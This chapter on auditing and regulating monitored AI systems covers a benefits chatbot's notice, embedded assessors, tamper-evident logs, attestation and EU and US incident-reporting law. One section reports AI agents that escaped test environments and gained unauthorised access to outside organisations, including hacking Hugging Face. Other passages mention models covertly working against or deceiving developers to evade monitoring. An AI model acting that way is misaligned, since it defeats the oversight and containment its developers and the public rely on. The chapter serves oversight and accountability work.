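The notice below should appear before the first message, in the languages applicants use. Its time periods and promises are invented, and applicants can rely on each line only as far as the operator follows it.

| Line of the notice | Why it is there |
|---|---|
| "An AI system answers here. It can be wrong. Call us to confirm anything about a deadline or payment." | An applicant who trusts every answer will not report the wrong ones |
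| "We keep your messages, documents and answers for 12 months, or longer if you complain or appeal." | It gives a period, and it matches the rule that a complaint stops deletion |
| "Software checks almost all conversations for wrong advice, fraud and signs of danger." | It names categories without thresholds. "All" would be false, because the detector missed 1% of June's conversations |
| "Our staff read the conversations it flags and a random sample of others, about one in 60 in total." | This was roughly the share in June. Without the figure, people may assume that staff read everything or nothing |
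| "[Vendor] runs the AI model. It keeps a copy for 30 days, may read it for safety checks and may not train AI on it." | It discloses the third party. The contract must contain the same terms |
| "Asking about income or a change at home will not start a fraud investigation." | It reassures people who need advice before they report a change. Fraud staff must have no permission to search for such questions |
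| "We may contact the police or emergency services if staff believe someone is in immediate danger, or if the law requires it." | It separates judgement from legal duty and makes clear that a person decides. If the agency also refers suspected fraud, it must add that |
| "If our checks block an answer or change the AI model, we will tell you at once." | It rules out covertly weakened advice |
| "If we suspend your account, we will tell you why. A different member of staff will decide your appeal within five working days." | It promises a reason, a fresh reviewer and an answer well before a one-month deadline |
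| "You can ask for your record, including any flags and the dates when staff read it." | Few people would know to ask for flags |
| "You can claim by phone or at an office instead. This will not affect your claim." | She can refuse the monitoring without giving up the benefit |
| "Version of 1 December 2026. See earlier versions." | She can prove what the agency had told her on the day she typed |

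When a detector blocks an answer, the applicant needs a second, shorter message: "Our checks stopped this answer. You may have done nothing wrong. A caseworker can help on [number]; please quote 4821." The reference number lets the caseworker find the log entry, so the applicant doesn't have to explain a painful situation again. If the applicant called on the day of a deadline, the entry would also show that she had tried to send her documents in time.

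## Giving auditors access and records they can check

An applicant can tell whether the agency answered her own appeal within five working days, as its notice promises, but not whether it does so for everyone, or how many conversations "almost all" covers. An auditor can find out both of these things if the agency gives her enough access and she can check that nobody has changed the records since the system produced them.

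### Five levels of access

The table compares five levels of access to the housing assistant. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | What the auditor can establish | Cost | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Whether the agency has written rules, and whether they contradict each other | A few days | Some business secrets, little personal data |
| Answers to queries | Totals, such as flags per week, if the agency runs the queries honestly | A few hours of an engineer's time per query | Totals only, though a very small group can reveal who is in it |
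| Samples of logs | Whether reviewers judged individual conversations correctly | About 42 hours to read 500 conversations once | Applicants' private messages |
| Live systems | Whether the log and the detectors handle her own test cases as the agency claims | Several weeks, with an engineer to supervise | Detector settings and security weaknesses |
| Resident staff | How staff make decisions, including problems they discuss but never write down | Months of salaries, plus vetting and desks | Much of what employees can see |

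How much access the auditor needs depends on what she is checking. To check how fast the agency answers appeals, she needs only dates, and reading the conversations would expose applicants without improving the check. But to judge whether a reviewer wrongly dismissed a flag, she has to read the conversation.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has worked at several of these levels. To review a pilot risk report that Anthropic wrote in 2025, METR used internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol through the API, with access to the model's raw reasoning. But it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. An auditor can have deep technical access but little freedom to publish, so readers need to know the terms for both.

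The case for resident staff is that many problems lie outside the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Others depend on procedures around the model, such as whether the company's monitors cover all its deployments, which an auditor can't check by testing only the model.

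### Embedded assessors in autumn 2026

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator with continuing access inside an AI company. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to give embedded assessors access like an employee's. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), this access lets them follow decisions as the company makes them, speak directly to staff and verify that the company keeps its safety commitments.

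Anthropic had started giving a METR team this access by 15 October, when it published *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026). Six METR employees work with Anthropic's equipment and internal tools, and Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

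Even without a veto, a company can redact most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

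METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether any findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they have to place a lot of trust in METR's reading of the redacted evidence, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Under the terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

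| Assessor | What it examines | Terms and limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models, with employee-like access | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; restrictions on using what employees say |
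| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that its monitors may have missed | METR sets its own priorities, but within one training run and the agreed access |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception | Six weeks; no published results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | It will publish some findings, but works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

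OpenAI says these first assessments focus on alignment and safeguards "during training and internal use" (quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz, 2026). They do not focus on how OpenAI monitors its customers' conversations. OpenAI and METR have a preliminary agreement on a further assessment of OpenAI's monitors, which is closer to that question. For now, a deployer such as the housing agency can't cite these assessments as evidence that its vendor would notice misuse of the assistant.

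Transluce has published the terms of its pilot assessment with OpenAI in unusual detail. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can read the raw reasoning of a handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to provide it. Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". It will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

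Apollo's terms show why even an assessor working on site needs written records. Suppose an engineer mentions in conversation that a monitor was off for a weekend. Apollo explained in a thread quoted by Mowshowitz that it can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. With a complete log of the monitor's activity, Apollo could establish the fact without OpenAI's confirmation.

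Critics say OpenAI has not kept its September promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

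A dispute about scope followed within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Faisal reports in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) that OpenAI calls this a mischaracterisation. OpenAI had promised access to "selected" models and "relevant" training data, which could support either reading. An agreement that named the models, training runs and dates would have left less room for dispute.

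Delays need a limit too. A company may need a few weeks to fix a flaw before attackers read about it, but its customers keep using the flawed system in the meantime. A contract can address both concerns by setting a maximum delay and requiring the company to warn affected customers privately at once.

### An audit of the June report

Vague questions such as "is the monitoring good?" produce vague audits. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims, an approach that borrows from auditing in other industries. The housing agency's June report makes several such claims, including that the detector examined 99% of conversations and that 8.3% of its flags were correct. An auditor could check them in this order:

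1. Fix the version. The auditor lists every model snapshot, set of standing instructions, detector and threshold in use during June, with dates. The vendor replaced the snapshot on 9 June, so she treats the days before and after as two systems. If she wants to rerun old cases, she asks early whether the old snapshot is still available. Another host may have kept it: Abraham and Bucknall found that Amazon's Bedrock service listed Claude 3 Haiku for 143 days after Anthropic had retired it from its own API.

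2. Reconcile the counts. The web server recorded 3,000,000 conversations, and the monitoring log contains 2,970,000. Suppose the vendor charges per request and an average conversation takes four. The vendor's bill should then show about 12,000,000 requests, 120,000 more than the log, which matches the 30,000 conversations that the agency says it lost on 12 June. If the bill showed 12,400,000, the agency would have to explain the other 400,000. They might be automatic retries, or conversations that bypassed the log. A bill is good evidence here because the vendor has no reason to leave requests out.

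3. Draw the sample. Once the agency can no longer change the June log unnoticed, the auditor picks 200 flagged and 200 unflagged conversations with her own random numbers. If the agency offered a sample instead, it could leave out embarrassing cases. Her sample also tests whether the records are complete. If 1% of the records in both groups had parts missing, she would have a 98% chance of drawing at least one of them.

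4. Rescore it blind. Two welfare advisers read all 400 conversations in random order, without the detector's scores or the agency's decisions. Suppose the agency's reviewers had confirmed 17 of the 200 flags, and the advisers confirm those and five more. Across all 32,343 flags, that would mean about 800 correct flags that reviewers had dismissed, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 260 to 1,900. Those applicants never received a correction. The 200 unflagged conversations mainly stop the advisers from assuming that everything they read is suspicious; they are far too few for estimating recall.

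5. Insert planted cases. June is over, so the auditor does this in July with the same detector. She feeds prepared examples of harmful advice to the detector, as described earlier for estimating recall. She also holds 300 ordinary conversations through the public website and looks for them in the log. If all 300 are there, the agency probably fails to log less than 1% of conversations, provided that its staff can't recognise her test accounts and that the gaps do not cluster in cases unlike hers.

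6. Follow ten flags to their outcome. For each one, she traces the path from the flag to the review, the decision, the message to the applicant and the effect on her claim. Ten flags are too few to estimate an error rate, but they can reveal a broken link. If a quarter of cases went wrong somewhere along the way, ten would include at least one of them 94% of the time. She might find, for instance, that reviewers had recorded a correction as "sent" when it was still waiting in another department's queue.

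7. Report the exceptions. An exception is any mismatch between a claim and the evidence. The report gives the size of each one, the agency's explanation and whether the auditor accepts it, along with every request that the agency refused. The agency may correct factual errors and ask her to remove personal data, but it may not delete a finding.

These checks are better at showing what went wrong than why. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish an audit, which examines a system's results, from assurance, which also examines how people design, build and run it. Their assurance procedure includes interviews with everyone from an organisation's leaders to the people its system affects. At a housing agency, for example, an interview might reveal that reviewers dismiss flags too quickly because managers set them a daily target. The researchers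 tried the procedure on two systems, including a government agency's tool for allocating housing assistance, and asked six experts about it. The results were encouraging, but they say only larger and longer studies could establish the procedure's practical value.

### Tamper-evident logs

The auditor's sample is of little use if someone could have edited the log before she drew it. A system can make later edits detectable with a hash function, which turns any record into a short code called a hash. The same record always gives the same hash, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 256-bit hashes and is designed to make finding two records with the same hash practically impossible.

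The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain. The system computes each entry's hash from the entry itself and the hash before it. If someone edits entry 40,000, its hash changes, and so do all the hashes that follow. But an insider could recompute them all within seconds, and the chain would look intact. The agency therefore has to give the latest hash to someone outside its control, for example by sending it to the auditor every day. If someone later edits an entry that hash covers, the recomputed chain won't match the auditor's copy.

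Checking a single entry in a chain takes a lot of data. To prove that the first of 100,000 entries belongs to the chain, the agency has to supply the hashes of the contents of all the others. A Merkle tree reduces the data needed. The system hashes each record, combines neighbouring hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results until a single hash, the root, remains. The auditor keeps the root.

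For example, suppose a tree has four records with the codes 14, 45, 83 and 27. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so this example uses two-digit codes and combines two codes by taking the last two digits of 7 × left + 3 × right.

| Part of the tree | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Records 1 and 2 | 7 × 14 + 3 × 45 = 233 | 33 |
| Records 3 and 4 | 7 × 83 + 3 × 27 = 662 | 62 |
| Root | 7 × 33 + 3 × 62 = 417 | 17 |

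The agency sends the auditor the root, 17. Months later it shows her record 3 and wants to prove that nobody has changed it. She computes the record's code, 83, and the agency gives her the codes for record 4 (27) and the first pair (33). She combines 83 and 27 to get 62, then 33 and 62 to get 17, which matches her root. If someone had edited record 3 and its code had become 50, the second pair's code would be 31 and the root would be 24.

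She needed two hashes from the agency for a tree of four records, and each additional hash doubles the number of records the tree can hold. Seventeen hashes are enough for 2¹⁷ = 131,072 records, so proving one record's place among 100,000 takes at most 17. With SHA-256, that is 544 bytes, less than a short email. Proving one record's place among all three million conversations in June would take 22 hashes. The auditor also doesn't need to see any other applicant's conversation.

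The two-digit codes are only for illustration, because with 100 possible values a forger would quickly find a false record with the right code. SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible values. Cryptographers sometimes break a hash function, so the agency should be able to re-hash its old logs with a new one.

The technique is mature, and web browsers already rely on public logs built as Merkle trees to check the certificates that identify websites. Computing the hashes for the housing assistant would take almost no computing power. The organisational part is harder, because someone outside the agency has to receive the roots, keep them and notice when one fails to arrive.

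A tamper-evident log reveals later changes, but not entries that were false from the start, such as when the assistant's software records the wrong model snapshot. It also doesn't reveal conversations that were never logged, so the auditor compares the log with the vendor's bill and looks for her own test conversations. If the agency sends out a root only at midnight, staff can alter that day's entries until then without being detected, so sending one every few minutes would be safer. The agency could also send the auditor and the regulator different roots, each matching a different version of the log, but publishing one root for everyone prevents this.

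### Matching the served model to the tested one

The first step of the audit is weak because the agency logs whatever snapshot name the vendor reports, and Abraham and Bucknall found that outsiders can't check that name.

Auditors can also use hashes to check that a model hasn't changed. A model is a set of files, so it can be hashed, and changing a single weight changes the hash. The host Replicate already identifies each deployment by its hash and keeps old versions available. According to Abraham and Bucknall, an evaluator who records the hash during a test can later verify that the host is serving an identical copy. They found no equivalent at any other company or host in their sample, and conclude that there is no fundamental technical obstacle to offering one.

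A hash supplied by the host still leaves some room for doubt. A dishonest host could report the hash of the tested model while answering with a cheaper one. An outsider who has the files can compute the hash herself, but she can't see which files the host's computers have loaded. For that, she needs a signed statement from secure hardware, known as remote attestation:

1. During the safety test, the evaluator records the hash of the model and of the software that runs it.
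2. Later, the auditor sends the host a fresh random number.
3. The host's processor computes the hash of what it has loaded and signs it together with her number, using a secret key tied to the chip.
4. She checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the hash with the evaluator's.

The auditor's random number prevents the host from resending an old statement. The developer can keep the weights secret, since the auditor sees only their hash.

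Parts of this are already in commercial use. Since 2024, Apple devices have sent requests to the company's Private Cloud Compute service only to servers that can prove they run software listed in a public tamper-evident log. Nvidia sells AI chips with a secure mode, and Zhu, Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that this mode slowed most typical language-model queries by less than 7%. The engineering is a bigger obstacle than the slowdown, because a large model runs on many chips at once and its operators often change the surrounding software. Each change produces a new hash that someone has to check.

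Security is the bigger concern. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract signing keys from servers with secure Intel and AMD processors. An attacker can then use a key to sign false statements. The attack requires physical access to the server, which outside hackers usually lack. But an auditor needs protection against a dishonest host, who has that access because the host owns the server. Attestation makes cheating harder and riskier, but not impossible.

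The hash also has to cover more than the weights, or the vendor can still silently update the instructions and filters around the model. Abraham and Bucknall would require companies to log and disclose changes to such components within a fixed period. They would also require a full re-evaluation when a change shifts the system's abilities or refusals beyond a set threshold, and updated documentation when its behaviour drifts on a large set of fixed prompts.

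A deployer can already use a simple version of that last test. The housing agency could send the same 200 questions to the model every night, several times each, and investigate whenever the answers change by more than their usual variation. This can show that something has changed but not what, and it will miss any change that doesn't affect the answers to those 200 questions.

### Personal data in the records

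Auditors need to read real conversations, which applicants wrote in confidence. If the agency removes names before handing over the sample, the records no longer match their hashes, and the auditor can't tell whether the agency removed anything else.

The system can avoid this by hashing each field of a record separately and then combining those hashes into the record's hash. The agency can then withhold the applicant's name and date of birth and supply only their hashes, and the auditor can still confirm that the rest of the record is original. The system also needs to hash a random number with each field. Otherwise anyone could discover the date of birth by hashing the roughly 36,500 dates in a century and looking for a match. When the retention period ends, the agency deletes both the text and the random numbers. The tree stays intact, and the remaining hashes reveal practically nothing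 about the applicant.

This works for names stored in their own field, but not for a message such as "Daniel moved out after the police came". For free text, the agency has to limit how the auditor reads the conversations. She can work on the agency's premises, read only the conversations in her sample, take no copies and leave an entry in the access log for each one. EU data protection law also requires a legal basis for her access and allows her to see only what the audit needs. Drawing a sample of 400 conversations instead of copying the whole log helps meet that limit and costs less.

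### Who pays the auditor

An auditor who depends on a company for income has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, and that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

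Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses and governments deploy AI, so it has a commercial interest in their trusting AI products. Its findings may still be right, but findings backed by evidence that others can check deserve more weight.

Refusing payment makes an assessor more independent, but it can still depend on the company for what it needs to do the work. Transluce accepts no money from OpenAI for its pilot, but OpenAI provides the computing power, devices and desks. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

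The housing agency could pay a fixed fee to a public audit office, which would choose the auditor, set a term of several years and receive the report at the same time as the agency. The agency could then neither pick a lenient auditor nor dismiss a strict one. This arrangement is harder to set up for leading AI developers, because few organisations have the expertise to assess them and many of those organisations already work with the developers.

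### Terms of service and a legal safe harbour

A university or welfare charity could test a vendor's model without an invitation by buying ordinary access, but the contract may forbid this. Abraham and Bucknall report that the AI company Cohere's terms prohibit using its service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". Together AI, which hosts models, also bans "competitive analysis or benchmarking". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI instead restrict the use of their services for competing products, with wording that could cover some benchmarking.

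Companies sometimes enforce such terms. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API under a clause on competing products, and according to press reports that Abraham and Bucknall cite, benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor with plenty of lawyers, so the case is weak evidence of how a company would treat a charity. But a charity that can't afford a lawsuit may be unwilling to risk breaking the terms.

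A deployer can negotiate an exception. The housing agency's contract should allow the agency, its auditor and any regulator to test the model and publish the results. This doesn't help outsiders who have no contract to negotiate, such as the charity.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour that would protect people who benchmark a model in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the company within a fixed period. Similar protections exist in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law.

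Companies could object that a competitor might pose as a researcher, send a model millions of questions, and use the answers to train a cheaper copy. To the company, this may look like a very thorough benchmark. A limit on the number of requests would help, since an audit of benefit advice needs only thousands of questions. The rule could also forbid testers from training models on the answers.

The condition that testers have no commercial purpose would keep out competitors, but it might also exclude professional auditors who charge a fee. A better condition would concern what testers do with the results, because an auditor who publishes them serves the public even if she is paid.

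Notifying the company too early can spoil a test. If the company knows which account belongs to the charity, it could give that account a better model or stricter filters. Testers should therefore be free to notify the company after they have collected their data but before they publish. If they have found a way to make the model do something dangerous, the company needs time to fix the problem before then.

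Good faith is hard to prove in advance. If a court decides only afterwards whether a tester qualified, cautious researchers may still decide not to test. A public body could register test plans and keep them confidential until the tests are over, so that a tester knows whether she qualifies before she begins.

Even if testers were protected from lawsuits, a company could still close their accounts. Longpre and colleagues therefore proposed a safe harbour for AI research in 2024, asking companies to commit not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A law would need to cover both, and even then it would protect only outside testing. The charity could show that the model gives wrong advice about rent arrears, but it would still have no right to see whether the agency's monitoring had detected the errors.

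## What regulators can require

Unlike a charity, a regulator may have the right to see how an agency monitors its AI system. How much it can demand depends mainly on the kind of harm a law covers. The EU's AI Act covers ordinary systems that make or influence decisions about people, as well as the most powerful models. Recent laws in California, New York and Illinois apply only to the companies that develop those models, and mainly address catastrophes the models might cause.

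### Logs and monitoring plans in the EU AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices (Annex I), and systems for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and deciding who gets public benefits.

Most of the duties fall on the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, defines the provider as the body that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

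A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the log must cover events relevant to three purposes: identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, the provider's monitoring, and the deployer's monitoring. Article 12 lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Other providers must decide which events are relevant. For example, a substantial change would be hard to identify without a record of the model snapshot, but Article 12 does not mention snapshots. It also does not require the log to be tamper-evident.

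Article 19 of the AI Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces on its website, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months can be too short. Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons were off on some of its traffic for eleven months, and a company that kept logs for only six months would have lost the first five months of records by the time it noticed.

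Article 26 also requires deployers to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If they have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, they must stop using it and inform the provider and the authorities.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to carry out post-market monitoring, which means they must keep checking a product after its release. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, the provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance, so waiting for complaints is not enough. The provider also needs a written monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation that authorities can demand for ten years.

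Article 72 sets no minimum for coverage, recall or sample size. It only requires monitoring to be proportionate to the technology and its risks. A provider could therefore write a plan around a detector whose misses nobody has counted, and a regulator who objected would have to argue that the plan was not proportionate.

### Reporting serious incidents

A serious incident is a malfunction or other incident that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

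- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces the EU AI Act in that country, as soon as the provider has established that a link to the AI system is reasonably likely. The European Commission's *Article 73* page gives the deadlines: 15 days after the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, ten days if someone has died, and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure or an infringement that affects people in several countries. The provider may submit an incomplete report first. The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days of being notified.

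These deadlines run from the day someone becomes aware of the incident, so a provider with a good detector may have to report within two weeks of the first harm, while one with a poor detector may lawfully report a year later. Article 72 requires active monitoring to prevent this, but it sets no standard for detection, so a regulator may find it hard to prove that a provider should have noticed sooner.

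### What is in force and what is pending

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk rules were due to start. One reason for the amendment was that the technical standards that providers need were late.

| Rule | Original date | Current date | Status in early December 2026 |
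|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | In force |
| High-risk uses listed in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | Pending |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | Pending |
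| Public authorities' older high-risk systems | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged | Pending |
| Binding template for the monitoring plan | 2 February 2026 | Dropped | Guidance with a voluntary template is due by 2 September 2027 |

The amendments postponed the chapter that contains Articles 12, 19 and 26, but not the one that contains Articles 72 and 73. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, however, and the rules that define those systems were also postponed. In its *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, Latvia's central bank therefore gives 2 December 2027 as the start of incident reporting for Annex III systems.

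There is no official template for a monitoring plan yet. If the European Commission publishes its voluntary template on the last permitted day, providers of Annex III systems will have three months to use it. The Commission has published a draft template for incident reports with *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*.

### General-purpose models and their Code of Practice

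The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and give information to companies that build on them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also assess and reduce that risk, protect the model against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

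The Act does not specify how developers should do this, but a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives details that developers can follow to demonstrate compliance. Its safety chapter commits signatories to monitoring their models after release and suggests methods such as bug bounties, user feedback and privacy-preserving analysis of logs. It also commits them to giving independent evaluators free access and not retaliating against them for good-faith testing. This gives outside testers of signatories' models part of the safe harbour they otherwise lack, though only for systemic risks.

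act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the deadlines for incident reports. A developer has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends an update every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The Code also requires it to keep its incident records for at least five years.

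These duties mainly address systemic risk, but incident reporting also covers some everyday uses. If someone died after following a chatbot's medical advice, the developer might have to report the death within ten days. Developers would rarely have to report a wrong answer about a housing benefit.

The 2026 amendments also make the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, which would include ChatGPT. If the office suspects a breach, its officials can enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. They can order the company to keep data it would otherwise delete, and appoint outside auditors to help. A company that refuses to cooperate risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that would be up to €5 million a day.

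The office must publish its decisions on breaches and on binding commitments, including the company's name and any fine. The records behind a decision can stay confidential.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

The first known use of these enforcement powers concerned AI agents that had left their test environments. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the AI Office had sent questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered some documents, but the office considered them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews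 report.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible, said the questions covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". They therefore concerned how the companies monitor their models in general, not only the two incidents.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations. They could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, so it had not found that either company broke the law.

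It is unclear whether the Act covers the incidents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system is put on the market. If the agents ran on unreleased models in what was meant to be a sealed environment, the companies could argue that the exclusion applies.

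One reply is that the exclusion covers only work done before release, so it would not protect a test of a model that customers were already using. A weaker reply is that the exclusion does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach real companies. It is weaker because the Act uses that term for planned trials outside the laboratory, which do not include an escape.

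The European Commission says in its FAQ that the rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also apply to agents, so calling a system an "agent" does not exempt it from the law.

The research exemption matters less for the questions about monitoring. Both companies sell models in the EU, and it would be hard to describe customers' use of those models as research, whatever a court decides about the tests. The Commission could find fault with how the companies monitor that use even if the incidents fell outside the Act.

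### Frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the strictest duties. They must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

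A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the same office, or 24 hours to alert an authority if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers deaths or injuries that result from stolen model weights or loss of control over a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

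Reporting incidents in this last category depends heavily on monitoring, since a developer that does not check what its agents do is unlikely to discover such deception. But the law does not specify how much developers must monitor. It would probably not have required reports on the agents that hacked outside companies during tests, unless they had deceived their developers in this way or created a catastrophic risk.

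The public can read the frameworks but not the incident reports, which are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary of the reports each year. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. They must also publish safety frameworks, and a first violation can cost up to $1 million, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

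None of the three laws would help an applicant misinformed by a benefits assistant, because the agency is not a frontier developer and a missed deadline is not a catastrophe. If the agency's vendor is a large developer, the Illinois audits could still provide independent evidence about the vendor's safety procedures, but they are unlikely to show how often its model gives wrong advice about rent.

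### What makers of medical devices already report

Regulators have received monitoring data about medical devices for decades. In the United States, Part 803 of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulations gives manufacturers 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their device may have caused or contributed to. They have five working days if protecting the public requires urgent action. Hospitals must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer, usually within ten working days.

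Manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. If an infusion pump's software freezes and a nurse notices before the patient misses a dose, the manufacturer would probably have to report it. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, by contrast, an incident counts as serious only if it leads to harm, so a provider that catches a dangerous fault in time may have nothing to report.

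Manufacturers keep a file on each event for two years or for the expected life of the device, whichever is longer, and FDA staff may inspect and copy it. The agency publishes most reports in a searchable database after removing patients' details. Doctors and journalists can look for patterns there without asking the manufacturer.

The FDA warns that the database cannot be used to calculate how often a device fails, because many events go unreported and the reports do not show how many devices are in use. A public register of AI incidents would have the same weakness. A manufacturer with 200 reports may have a worse product than one with 20, or ten times as many customers, or staff who report problems more conscientiously. To compare the two, a reader would need the number of uses and an estimate of the missed cases for each, like the figures in the housing agency's June report.

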